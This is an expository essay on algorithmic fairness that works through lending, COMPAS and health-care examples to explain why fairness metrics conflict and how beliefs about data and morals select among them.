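# Choosing a moral worldview before a fairness metric: what counts as bias in decision systems

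## Disparities, error rates and why fairness metrics conflict

Banks, employers, universities and public agencies use statistical models to help decide whom to lend to, hire, admit or investigate. Algorithmic fairness is the field that studies how these decisions affect different groups, mostly those that discrimination law protects, such as races or sexes. Its main tools are fairness metrics, which are formulas that compare a rate, such as the share of applications a bank approves, across groups. Researchers have proposed dozens of these metrics, and a system that is fair by one metric is often unfair by another. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace this conflict to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers on educational and employment tests proposed several definitions of a fair test and showed that they cannot all hold at once.

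If a lender's model approves 64 of every 100 applicants from group A and 32 of every 100 from group B, the gap is a disparity, meaning a measured difference between groups in decisions or errors. Calling it a disparity doesn't imply that it wrongs anyone. A bias is a disparity that is wrongful or unjustified by some standard, and anyone who alleges bias has to state the standard.

The choice of standard matters because reasonable standards lead to different conclusions. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* locates the wrong in treatment that systematically disadvantages a social group, rather than in different treatment itself, since many such models are meant to sort people. The chapter lists six accounts of why such disadvantage is objectionable, and two of them are enough to produce disagreement about the lender. If the wrong lies in relying on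 irrelevant characteristics, a lender whose model tracks only repayment has done nothing wrong, even at 64 against 32. If it lies in compounding an earlier injustice, the same lender may have to give less weight to a low repayment rate that past mistreatment produced, and accept less accurate predictions as a result.

### Four outcomes and three metrics

Suppose 100 people from each group apply, and 60 in group A and 30 in group B are recorded as repaying. This assumes the lender knows how refused applicants would have behaved, whereas real lenders mostly see outcomes only for the people they approved. A group's base rate, *p*, is the share of its members with the outcome the model is meant to predict. In this example, *p* is 0.6 for group A and 0.3 for group B.

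The lender approves or refuses, and the applicant repays or defaults, so each case falls into one of four combinations. A table that counts the cases in each combination is called a confusion matrix.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays (true positive, TP) | 48 | 24 |
| Approved, defaults (false positive, FP) | 16 | 8 |
| Refused, would have repaid (false negative, FN) | 12 | 6 |
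| Refused, would have defaulted (true negative, TN) | 24 | 62 |
| Approval rate | 64% | 32% |
| True positive rate, TPR = TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate, FPR = FP / (FP + TN) | 40% | 11.4% |
| Positive predictive value, PPV = TP / (TP + FP) | 75% | 75% |

The true positive rate is the share of repayers whom the lender approves, and the false positive rate is the share of defaulters whom it approves. The predictive value is the share of approved people who repay.

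"Positive" is only a label for one of the two predictions. In lending, a false positive is someone who gets a loan and then defaults. In a criminal court, where the positive prediction is usually "high risk", a false positive is someone the court treated as dangerous but who stayed out of trouble. Even within one field, the same decision can help one person and hurt another. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) describe a drug with severe side effects, which benefits patients who have the disease and harms those who do not. They point out that the standard metrics implicitly assign the same value to a positive decision for both.

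Below, D = 1 means approval, Y = 1 means repayment, and the vertical bar means "among". Most of the debate concerns three metrics.

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity or independence, holds when the approval rates are equal:

P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B)

An auditor can check statistical parity from the decisions alone. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, notes that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. For example, the four-fifths rule in American employment law compares selection rates between groups.

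Equalized odds, a form of what the literature calls separation, holds when repayers have the same chance of approval in both groups, and defaulters do too:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, B)
P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, B)

This one needs to know who really repays, and Bargh stresses that reliable information of that sort is often missing.

Predictive parity, a form of sufficiency, holds when a given prediction is right equally often in every group. For approvals:

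P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, B)

Many authors check only positive predictions, as we do here. Full sufficiency extends the condition to refusals, and the lender would fail it because 12 of the 36 people it refused in group A would have repaid (33%), compared with 6 of 68 in group B (9%).

So the lender meets predictive parity on its approvals, fails statistical parity by a factor of two, and meets only the half of equalized odds that requires equal true positive rates. The critic and the lender can both cite correct figures. The critic can point to the approval figures of 64 and 32, and the lender can answer that approved applicants in both groups are equally likely to repay. The critic can then cite the false positive rates, since the lender approves 40% of group A's eventual defaulters and only 11% of group B's.

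### Why unequal base rates force a choice

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used only the arithmetic of the table to show why even a better designer would not satisfy all three.

Start with the people who repay, a share *p* of the group. The lender approves a fraction TPR of them, so approved repayers make up *p* × TPR of the group. For each approved repayer there are (1 − PPV)/PPV approved defaulters; at a predictive value of 0.75 that is one for every three. Multiplying gives the share of the group that the lender approves and that then defaults. Dividing by the share that defaults, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate:

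FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false positive rate is 1.5 × 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.40 for group A and 0.43 × 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.114 for group B. The last two factors are the same in both groups, so the difference comes entirely from the first, which depends only on the base rate. If two groups have equal predictive values and equal true positive rates but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ, whatever variables the model uses and whether or not group membership is one of them.

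The lender can therefore choose which equality to give up. It could keep the predictive value at 75% and lower group A's false positive rate to 11.4%, but by the identity, group A's true positive rate would then fall from 80% to 23%, and the lender would turn away more than three quarters of the people in A who would have repaid. Or it could equalize both error rates by making its decisions about group B less accurate, for example by deciding roughly 42% of B's applications with a lottery that approves four in five. Group B's true positive rate would stay at 80%, but its false positive rate would rise to 40% and the predictive value of an approval would drop to 46%.

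Even then statistical parity fails. The approval rate in a group is *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR, so when both error rates match, the gap in approvals is

(p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR)

or 0.3 × 0.4, which is 12 points: 64 approvals against 52. The gap closes only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, and a lender with equal TPR and FPR approves repayers and defaulters equally often. It might as well draw names from a hat.

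Statistical parity and predictive parity can both hold if predictive parity covers approvals only. If the lender approves a random half of the 64 group A applicants it had previously approved, it approves 32 people in each group, of whom 24 repay. But 36 of the 68 people it refuses in group A would have repaid, against 6 of 68 in group B. Full sufficiency also requires equal repayment rates among the people refused. It can hold alongside statistical parity only if the groups have equal base rates, because a group's base rate is the average of the repayment rates among its approved and refused members, weighted by their numbers.

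| Lender's rule | Approved (A / B) | TPR (A / B) | FPR (A / B) | PPV (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64 / 32 | 80% / 80% | 40% / 11.4% | 75% / 75% |
| Equalized odds | 64 / 52 | 80% / 80% | 40% / 40% | 75% / 46% |
| Statistical parity | 32 / 32 | 40% / 80% | 20% / 11.4% | 75% / 75% |

Many systems produce a probability instead of a yes or no. For these systems, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a parallel theorem about three conditions. Calibration within groups means that, for example, 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 turn out positive. Balance for the positive class means that people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class is the same condition for people who turn out negative.

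Their proof fits on the lending example. Let *x* be the average score of defaulters and *y* that of repayers. Under the two balance conditions, *x* and *y* are the same in A and B. Under calibration, the scores in each group add up to its number of repayers. That gives two equations:

40x + 60y = 60
70x + 30y = 30

The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so every defaulter scores zero and every repayer scores one. The three conditions cannot all hold if the predictions are less than perfect. If group B also had 60 repayers, the two equations would be identical and many values of *x* and *y* would satisfy them.

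The theorem has two exceptions: perfect prediction and equal base rates. Even perfect prediction would not produce statistical parity here, because a lender with perfect foresight would approve 60 people in group A and 30 in group B. Chouldechova's identity, which concerns only positive predictions, has another exception for a lender so cautious that it never approves a defaulter, but that lender's refusals would still be wrong at different rates in the two groups. Kleinberg and colleagues add that their result holds for any method of assigning scores, so a panel of loan officers working from paper files faces the same constraint.

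### What the theorems rule out

The impossibility results rule out satisfying all the metrics exactly and at once, but a gain on one metric doesn't always make another worse. Suppose better information raises the lender's predictive value from 75% to 90% in both groups while the true positive rate stays at 80%. The false positive rates fall to 13.3% and 3.8%, so the gap between them shrinks from 29 points to under 10. The gap in approvals also narrows, from 32 points to 27, and no metric gets worse.

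Exact equality is also a stricter target than most practitioners set. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed small differences between groups and searched for models, both analytically and on five real datasets. They found large sets of models that come close to equality on false positives, false negatives and predictive value together, even with a moderate difference in base rates. In their experiments, a tight limit on how many people could be selected, such as a fixed number of loans, often made such models easier to find. These findings are compatible with Kleinberg and colleagues' proof that nearly satisfying their three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, because the room for compromise closes only as the tolerance shrinks towards zero. How reassuring the findings are depends on the tolerance. Bell and colleagues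 mention gaps of 2%, 5% or even 10% as possibly satisfactory, but a ten-point gap in false positive rates would affect many people in a system that handles a city's arrests.

Smola and Smola quantify the compromise for yes-or-no decisions. The gap in approval rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) is always at least the base-rate gap times TPR − FPR, a measure of how well the decision separates repayers from defaulters. The equalized-odds lender is exactly at this limit, with a 12-point gap in approvals and none in error rates. The original lender's two gaps add up to about 61 points, far above the limit of about 21 for a rule that informative. The limit is not always reachable, but a lender that blames its whole disparity on the impossibility theorem would need evidence beyond the theorem itself.

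Their main result is more pessimistic. They prove that whenever the data of two groups differ in any respect, a system can pass every test on a finite checklist and still fail some further test. The mathematics is fine, but the theorem counts any difference between the groups' data as "unfairness", even a difference in average age. It is better read as a theorem about disparities. There is always another disparity to find, and whether it is a bias is a separate question.

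### The COMPAS dispute

These results became famous through an argument over COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and compared them with arrests over the following two years. A positive prediction here means a score above "low", so it counts against the defendant.

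ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Both differences disadvantaged black defendants, and ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased.

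Northpointe replied that a high score meant the same thing for everyone. In ProPublica's own tables, 63% of the black defendants with higher scores were rearrested, as were 59% of the white ones, which supports Northpointe's claim fairly well. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp argued in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that the proper test was calibration, which COMPAS also passed.

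Each side was right by its own metric. Using the same data, Chouldechova put the base rates at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With those base rates, the identity implies that the false positive rate for black defendants would have been about 1.6 times as high as for white defendants even if the predictive values and true positive rates had been equal. The actual ratio was 1.9. She estimated that lowering the false positive rate for black defendants to the white level, while keeping predictive values equal, would have meant missing around 70% of black reoffenders, up from 28%.

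In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that a processing error had inflated the overall two-year recidivism rate in ProPublica's data from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands, but the base rates and predictive values above are probably too high.

### The question the mathematics leaves open

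No theorem could have settled which metric the two sides should use. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly make no recommendation on how to resolve such conflicts, and Wilms and Heitz call the choice philosophical as well as mathematical. Bell and colleagues write that what counts as fair depends partly on one's worldview. The word "worldview" is useful, but it covers two distinct things.

A worldview here has a moral part and a factual part, which is a belief about how the data relate to reality. Chouldechova questions that relation for COMPAS, because the outcome of interest is reoffending but the data record arrests. American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many people recorded as law-abiding may have committed crimes. If police catch offenders at different rates in different groups, the base rates are also misleading. Beliefs about the data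 range from taking the record as accurate for every group ("what you see is what you get") to holding that the groups do not really differ, whatever the record shows ("we're all equal").

The moral part is a view about which real differences may affect a decision, and about how a decision-maker should distribute the benefits and errors. Better data do little to settle it. Suppose two critics want the lender to approve more people from group B, and both might support statistical parity. The first accepts that 60 and 30 are accurate, but believes that group B's lower figure comes from decades of exclusion from good jobs and should not prevent its members from getting loans. The second believes that only ability to repay should count, and suspects that the record understates it for group B. An audit that proved the record accurate would answer the second critic but give the first no reason to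 change position.

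## What a decision is meant to measure and what the data record

A critic who suspects that the record understates group B's ability to repay is comparing that ability, which nobody can observe, with the figures used in its place. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) builds a mathematical framework around this comparison. The framework is abstract, but it shows which beliefs a fairness rule depends on, and later writers have adopted its terms.

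### Construct, record and decision

The framework describes a decision process as a chain of three spaces. A space is a set of people with a distance between each pair, which measures how much the two differ for the purpose of the decision. The construct space contains the qualities the decision-maker would use if they were visible. The observed space contains the scores, grades and histories that someone has collected. The decision space contains the outcomes, such as admission or refusal. Measurement maps the construct space to the observed space, and the algorithm maps the observed space to the decision space.

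Suppose, as a running example, that a college wants to admit students with potential, and believes that potential depends partly on grit, roughly the ability to persevere towards a goal. The college can't observe grit, so it uses a self-report survey, alongside school grades and the SAT, a standardized American admissions test. Other decisions rely on looser substitutes. An employer may judge applicants' knowledge of a job by their years of experience, and a parole board may judge a person's propensity to commit crime by their family's history of crime.

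The same three authors' revised version, *The (Im)possibility of Fairness* (Communications of the ACM, 2021), separates the inputs to a decision from the outcome being predicted. A college can mismeasure an input, such as an applicant's grit, or an outcome, such as success, if it equates success with first-year grades. The second mistake is harder to notice because the college will probably check its predictions against the same grades.

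Someone has to choose the construct before anyone can judge whether a record measures it accurately, and that choice is partly moral. Friedler and colleagues imagine three colleges with different admissions policies. One admits applicants for what they have achieved by the time they apply. Another looks for innate potential, regardless of how upbringing has affected it. A third aims to be a social equalizer and admits applicants from different class backgrounds at about the same rate. An SAT score could be an accurate measure of preparation at 18 and a very poor measure of potential at birth, so a college has to decide what it wants the SAT to measure before anyone can say whether the test is biased.

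### Two beliefs that are not opposites

"What you see is what you get", or WYSIWYG, is the belief that measurement hardly changes the distances between people. Formally, for some small number ε, such as 0.01, and for every two people *p* and *q*:

| distance in the construct(p, q) − distance in the record(p, q) | ≤ ε

If two applicants differ by 0.30 in preparation, their records must differ by between 0.29 and 0.31. Only differences count, so an exam that takes 0.05 off everybody's score still meets the condition. Read literally, the condition fails if even one applicant is badly mismeasured. But Friedler and colleagues think ordinary statistical methods can handle random errors under WYSIWYG. They worry about errors that fall more heavily on some groups.

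"We're all equal", or WAE, is a belief about the construct alone. It holds that groups have almost the same distribution of the relevant quality, although individuals within each group may differ by any amount. The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two groups' distributions are. It is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move along the scale for their distribution to match the other group's. Under WAE, this distance is close to zero for every pair of groups.

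WYSIWYG concerns the step from construct to record and WAE concerns only the construct, so a person can hold both. Someone who does would expect the record to show nearly equal groups. A recorded gap as large as 60 repayers to 30 means that at least one of the two beliefs is false. Both would be false if, for example, 60 people in group A and 45 in group B were really able to repay, because the groups would differ and the record would exaggerate the difference. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, mentions stranger possibilities, including one in which the group that is behind in the record is actually ahead.

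Friedler and colleagues define structural bias as measurement that distorts the distances between groups more than the distances within them. This is a formal version of measurement bias, the group differences added when a construct is recorded as data. Suppose average preparation is 0.60 in group A and 0.50 in group B, and the exam is in a language that B's members learned second, which lowers each of their scores by 0.20. The distance between the groups grows from 0.10 to 0.30, while the distances within each group do not change. Friedler and colleagues divide the change between groups by the average change within them, after adding a little random noise so that the divisor is never zero. They call the measurement structurally biased when this ratio exceeds a chosen limit. An exam that was equally unreliable for everyone would also distort distances within the groups, so the ratio would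 be lower.

The groups in this example also really differ, by 0.10, so structural bias does not imply WAE. The authors make the same point and add that people who suspect structural bias often assume WAE anyway, because they have no other way to reconstruct what the record has distorted. That assumption may be convenient, but knowing that a bias exists doesn't establish how large it is.

Test designers make the same distinction. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of methods for finding questions that work differently across groups, uses "impact" for a real group difference in the construct. A question functions differently when people from different groups tend to answer it differently despite having the same standing on the construct. Groups can therefore have unequal average scores on a test even when no question functions differently. A question that does function differently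 isn't automatically unfair, and the review treats a statistical flag as a reason to inspect the question's content. Friedler and colleagues cite research that found SAT verbal questions that functioned differently for African-American test-takers.

### Which rules each belief supports

The paper calls a decision process fair if people who are close in the construct receive similar decisions. This idea, known as individual fairness, comes from a 2012 paper by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. An algorithm can only compare records, but under WYSIWYG that is enough. Let δ be the largest error that measurement adds to a distance, and δ′ the largest error that the algorithm adds. Two applicants at distance *d* in the construct are at most *d* + δ apart in the record, and at most *d* + δ + δ′ apart in the decision. If all three numbers are small, similar people get similar decisions.

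The guarantee does not hold without WYSIWYG. In the language example, two equally prepared applicants, one from A and one from B, have scores 0.20 apart, and an algorithm that follows the scores will carry that difference into its decisions.

A yes-or-no decision can't guarantee that similar people are treated similarly, even when the record is perfect. If a college admits everyone with 1200 points or more, it refuses an applicant with 1190 and admits a nearly identical one with 1200. Moving the cutoff only changes which applicants this affects. The problem arises whenever there are applicants just above and just below the cutoff, as there will be in any large pool. Dwork and colleagues avoid it by comparing people's chances of an outcome instead of the outcomes themselves, so a lottery whose odds rise gradually with the score could pass their test. Few colleges would want to explain such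 a lottery to applicants, and a bank that approves loans by cutoff has to accept that its rule is individually unfair to someone near the line.

For groups, Friedler and colleagues use a different standard, which they call non-discrimination. It requires that the whole path from construct to decision not distort distances between groups more than distances within them. Their "group fairness mechanism" is a rule that gives all groups nearly the same distribution of decisions, which for a yes-or-no decision amounts to statistical parity. They prove that under WAE such a rule guarantees non-discrimination. If the groups are within ε of each other in the construct and within ε′ in the decisions, the distance between them changes by at most the larger of ε and ε′. The proof holds however distorted the record is.

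Without the "we're all equal" (WAE) assumption, equalizing decisions across groups can itself discriminate. In one counterexample, two groups differ in ability, and structural bias makes the difference look larger. A rule that gives both groups the same decisions removes the real difference as well as the exaggeration, so the abler group receives worse decisions than its ability warrants.

In the lending example, suppose 60 people in group A and 45 in group B can repay, but the record shows only 30 in B. The lender has 90 loans to give and can identify the applicants in each group who are most able to repay. If it follows the record, it approves 60 people in A and 30 in B, and refuses 15 people in B who would have repaid. If it instead approves 45 from each group, everyone in B who can repay gets a loan, and the 15 capable people it refuses are all in A. If 60 people in B could in fact repay,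 the equal split would refuse 15 capable people in each group, and neither group would have more reason to complain than the other.

Friedler and colleagues conclude that the choice of mechanism has to follow the choice of worldview, with individual mechanisms for WYSIWYG and group mechanisms for structural bias. Their own argument does not fully support the second pairing. Someone who believes in structural bias but not in WAE should use neither mechanism as it stands, and needs an estimate of how far the record is off for each group. They mention one attempt at this, a 2016 paper by Matthew Joseph and colleagues that tries to learn a separate relation between record and construct for every group.

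### Are groups equal, or should we treat them as equal?

WAE has two readings, and the distinction matters more than the original paper suggests. On the factual reading, groups do not differ in the construct. On the moral reading, they may well differ, but because of circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of a neighbourhood school, and the decision-maker should proceed as if the difference did not exist.

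Friedler and colleagues treat two assumptions as a single axiom because the mathematics is the same. One is that the groups in fact lie close together in the construct space. The other is that they lie close together because a college has defined the construct as the ability applicants would have had if their class backgrounds had been equal. Their theorem requires only that the groups lie close together.

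Whether the factual or the moral reading applies makes a difference to the people involved. Suppose a lender's record shows 60 repayers in group A and 30 in group B, and the lender approves 60 people from each group. If the factual reading is right, the record was wrong and all 60 borrowers in B can repay. If the record was right and the lender acts on the moral reading, at least 30 of the borrowers in B will default. That might still be the right policy, but someone has to bear the losses, and that may include the borrowers who default.

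As with the lender's two critics, better data could refute the factual reading but not the moral one. The readings also imply different remedies, a better measure if ability was mismeasured and better schools if bad schools stunted it. Someone who accepts the moral reading for one decision can still reject it for another. A medical school might use it when admitting students and reject it when certifying surgeons.

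### Individual and group fairness

The literature often presents individual and group fairness as rivals. Binns describes an employer whose model favours men when choosing whom to interview. After the employer adjusts the model, a man who no longer gets an interview complains that women with very similar qualifications got one. It seems the employer must choose between fairness to groups and fairness to this applicant.

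Binns argues that the conflict comes from unstated empirical and moral assumptions. "Treat similar people similarly" does not specify what makes two people similar. If a college concludes that adversity lowers the SAT scores of applicants from one group by an average of 100 points, it can treat a 1500 from that group as equivalent to a 1600 from another. This is an individual measure because it compares people one pair at a time, but the applicant with the higher raw score will make the same complaint. Some group measures also allow existing differences. Equal calibration, for instance, lets a model give one group more favorable predictions if that group's recorded outcomes are better.

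| Assumed cause of the disparity | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Compare raw scores | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Compare scores adjusted by group | Statistical parity |

On this view, the real disagreement is between the rows. The man who complains about the interviews has a case only if he disputes the assumption behind the adjustment, which might be that women had to overcome more to reach the same qualifications.

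This is convincing up to a point, though measures within a row can still give different results. Adding 100 points produces statistical parity only if it closes the whole gap. The larger problem is that each row mixes a factual claim with a moral one. Binns's lending example gives two reasons women might have worse repayment records than men: clerks were more lenient about men's late payments, and women were more often single parents with unpredictable expenses. The clerks' leniency is measurement bias, because it makes men look more reliable than they are. The unpredictable expenses may make it harder to repay, in which case the record is accurate and the objection is to the circumstances behind it. Binns equates WYSIWYG with the absence of structural discrimination, which excludes the lender's first critic, who accepts the record but objects to the history behind it.

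### A test of the record: health costs and health needs

Researchers can sometimes check the factual part of a worldview against a second record that is closer to the construct. In the best-known example, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American health systems used to select patients for an extra-care programme for people with complex health needs. The software predicted patients' medical costs for the coming year, on the theory that sicker people cost more.

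The team had data on 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualified for the programme automatically. The score was well calibrated for cost. At the median score, black patients had costs of $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. The software did not use race as an input. An auditor who treated cost as the right measure would have found little to object to.

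The result was very different when judged by health. At the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. This was because black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to getting care and to worse relations between black patients and the health system. They then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the line with sicker black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

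WYSIWYG was therefore false for cost as a measure of need. WAE was also false, because Black patients in the sample had 1.9 active conditions on average, against 1.2 for white patients. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample. Someone who tried to correct the structural bias with statistical parity, which selects equal proportions of both groups, would have harmed Black patients further by reducing their share of the programme from 17.7% to about 12%.

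The remedy was to change the label, the outcome that a model learns to predict. The researchers trained new models on the same kind of data, using different labels. The black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% with total cost as the label, 21.0% with avoidable costs from emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% with active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was modestly worse at predicting costs. The top 3% of patients it chose accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. When the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients, it found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A label that combined health and cost reduced this difference by 84%, to 7,758.

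Data on chronic conditions also depend on diagnosis, so they can miss illnesses in patients who can't get to a doctor. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists underdiagnosis among the common sources of biased medical labels. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also compared laboratory results and vital signs, and found that black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The finding is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of how doctors record diagnoses, but it still assumes that the programme exists to meet health needs. The researchers concede that its purpose was partly to save money. If a manager cared only about that, cost would be the construct, and the original software would have measured it well.

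### Newer tests of scores and labels

Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on the SAT in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, comparing scores with first-year grades at several of the twelve most selective private universities in the United States. If the scores understated disadvantaged students' preparation, those students should have earned better grades than their scores predicted. The researchers found that they didn't. This supports WYSIWYG for preparation at those colleges, but only for admitted students, and only if college grades don't share whatever bias the scores have. It isn't evidence about innate potential. The finding also may not generalize beyond elite colleges. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at a Public University System*, which covers students who entered a large urban system between 2010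 and 2019, reports contrary results on how well test scores predict success relative to school grades.

Often there is no better record to compare with. For such cases, *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes testing whether a model predicts the intended outcome better than it predicts something it should not track, such as race. The test recalibrates the model's score separately for each outcome, measures the prediction error for each person, and checks whether the errors for race are reliably larger. Coston applied it to models that predict law-school grades from admission test scores and college grades. The models passed for gender but failed for race. In the basic model, race was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of people, ahead of first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam.

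That 91% is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93% of the people in the data were white. After recalibration, a score with no information about race or grades would give everyone a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades. For about 93% of people, the error would be much smaller for race than for grades, so the score would seem to predict race better. The study's AUC results are a better indication. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and it doesn't depend on how common positive cases are. It was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades, which the model was trained to predict.

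Coston stresses that failing the test is inconclusive and that passing it would not validate the label. Applied to COMPAS, the test narrowly failed to show that the scores predict rearrest better than race does. Even a clear pass would not have shown that arrests are a good measure of offending.

Researchers can also add a known bias to real data and see what a model does with it. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy and treated the admissions officers' scores as correct. They then raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average of up to 2.5 points on a scale from 4 to 20, and trained models on the altered scores. The models used numerical summaries of the application texts. Gender was left out of the structured data, but it could still be predicted almost perfectly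 from the summaries (AUC 99.6%). At the largest bias, the models' top fifth of applicants included almost no women.

Their results before they added any bias show that auditors can't infer biased labels from a biased output alone. When they changed only the names, pronouns and other signs of gender in an application, the model trained on the admissions officers' original scores rated the male version 0.67 points lower. A model with a broader set of inputs, including more information about past academic performance, showed virtually no such effect. The first model had apparently used gender as a proxy for relevant facts missing from its summaries. Isley and colleagues suggest that the same thing could explain Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, which penalized résumés containing the word "women's" and which most people take as proof of biased hiring data.

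Their remedy is to have a language model score each application on hundreds of criteria that experts consider relevant, and predict only from those scores. In their experiments, this reduced the disparities and improved the quality of the admitted group. The method depends on the experts choosing criteria that fit the construct, so a college would first have to settle any disagreement about what it was selecting for.

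Where several imperfect labels exist, such as rearrest and failure to appear in court, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recommends checking whether a conclusion holds for all of them. Agreement is reassuring if the labels go wrong for different reasons. If heavier policing of a neighbourhood raises arrests for minor and serious offences alike, the two arrest rates will agree, but both will overstate the difference in offending between neighbourhoods.

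## How a belief about the data selects a metric

A model trained on records that exaggerate the difference between two groups will probably reproduce the exaggeration in its decisions. Yeom and Tschantz (2021), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, use this concern to choose between fairness metrics. They argue that two people who agree on what counts as discrimination can still need different metrics because they hold different beliefs about the data.

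Let gap(D) be the difference between two groups' approval rates, gap(Y) the difference in their recorded repayment rates, and gap(Y′) the difference in how many of them can really repay. All three are sizes, without a sign. A model shows disparity amplification when

gap(D) > gap(Y′)

so the lender's approvals differ by more than the groups' real ability does. For decisions with more than two outcomes, such as loan grades, Yeom and Tschantz add up the absolute differences between the groups' shares of each grade and halve the total.

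An auditor usually cannot observe the construct, and so cannot test for amplification directly. Yeom and Tschantz instead use the criterion to sort the metrics that an auditor can compute. This also requires construct accuracy, which is the share of people in each group whose decision matches the construct, averaged across groups. Without the averaging, a model could score well by being accurate only for the larger group. A perfect model approves exactly the people who can repay, so the gap in approval rates between groups equals the gap in ability to repay.

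A belief about the data "motivates" a metric, in their sense, if it guarantees two things:

1. Every model that meets the metric avoids amplification.
2. Every perfect model meets the metric.

A metric that fails the first condition is too lax, and one that fails the second is too strict. Yeom and Tschantz use exact versions of the two beliefs. Under WYSIWYG, the record equals the construct for every person, and under WAE, the construct is statistically independent of group membership.

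### Statistical parity and equalized odds

Under statistical parity, gap(D) is zero and so can't exceed gap(Y′), which means the first condition holds whatever one believes about the data. The second condition requires WAE. If equal shares of both groups can repay, a lender that approves exactly those people approves both groups at the same rate. WAE also makes the metric necessary, because when gap(Y′) is zero, any difference in approval rates is amplification.

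If WAE is false, statistical parity rules out the perfect model and limits construct accuracy to

1 − ½ gap(Y′)

In the lending example, the record shows 60 repayers in group A and 30 in group B. If the record is accurate, the ceiling is 85%. A lender could reach it by approving the 60 people in A who can repay, along with the 30 in B who can and 30 in B who can't. Its decisions would be correct for everyone in A and for 70% of the people in B.

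For equalized odds, the proof uses the identity that gave the gap in approvals when both error rates match:

gap(D) = gap(Y) × |TPR − FPR|

WYSIWYG, the belief that the record is accurate, motivates equalized odds for two reasons. A perfect lender meets the metric, because its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in both groups. The metric also keeps the gap in approvals from exceeding the gap in the record, which is the real gap under WYSIWYG. The approval gap equals the recorded gap multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates, which is at most 1. For example, a lender with rates of 0.8 and 0.2 in both groups approves 56 of 100 people in A and 38 of 100 in B, a gap of 18 points, compared with 30 in the record.

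If the record is biased, both conditions can fail. Suppose 60 people in each group can repay, but the record shows only 30 in B. The same lender still meets equalized odds on the record, but all 18 points are now amplification. A perfect lender would approve 60 people in each group and fail an audit based on the record, because it would appear to have approved none of A's 40 recorded defaulters but 30 of B's 70.

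### Predictive parity and calibration

Yeom and Tschantz's version of predictive parity covers refusals as well as approvals, which makes it full sufficiency. Let *r* be the repayment rate among the people a lender refuses. Each group's base rate is a weighted average of PPV and *r*, and if both are the same in the two groups, subtracting one group's average from the other's gives

gap(Y) = gap(D) × |PPV − *r*|

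This is the equalized-odds identity with the record and the decisions swapped, so the effect reverses, and the gap in approvals is now at least as large as the gap in the record. If, in both groups, 75% of approved applicants repay and 20% of refused applicants would have repaid, the lender has to approve about 73 people in A and 18 in B. Under WYSIWYG, any imperfect lender that meets this metric amplifies the disparity.

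The gap in approval rates between two groups has almost no upper limit, even when predictions mean the same thing in both. Suppose a lender approves 99% of group A and 1% of group B, a gap of 98 points. It can choose individuals so that, in both groups, 60.3% of the people it approves repay and 29.7% of the people it refuses would have repaid. Yeom and Tschantz prove that a model like this exists for any base rates strictly between 0 and 1.

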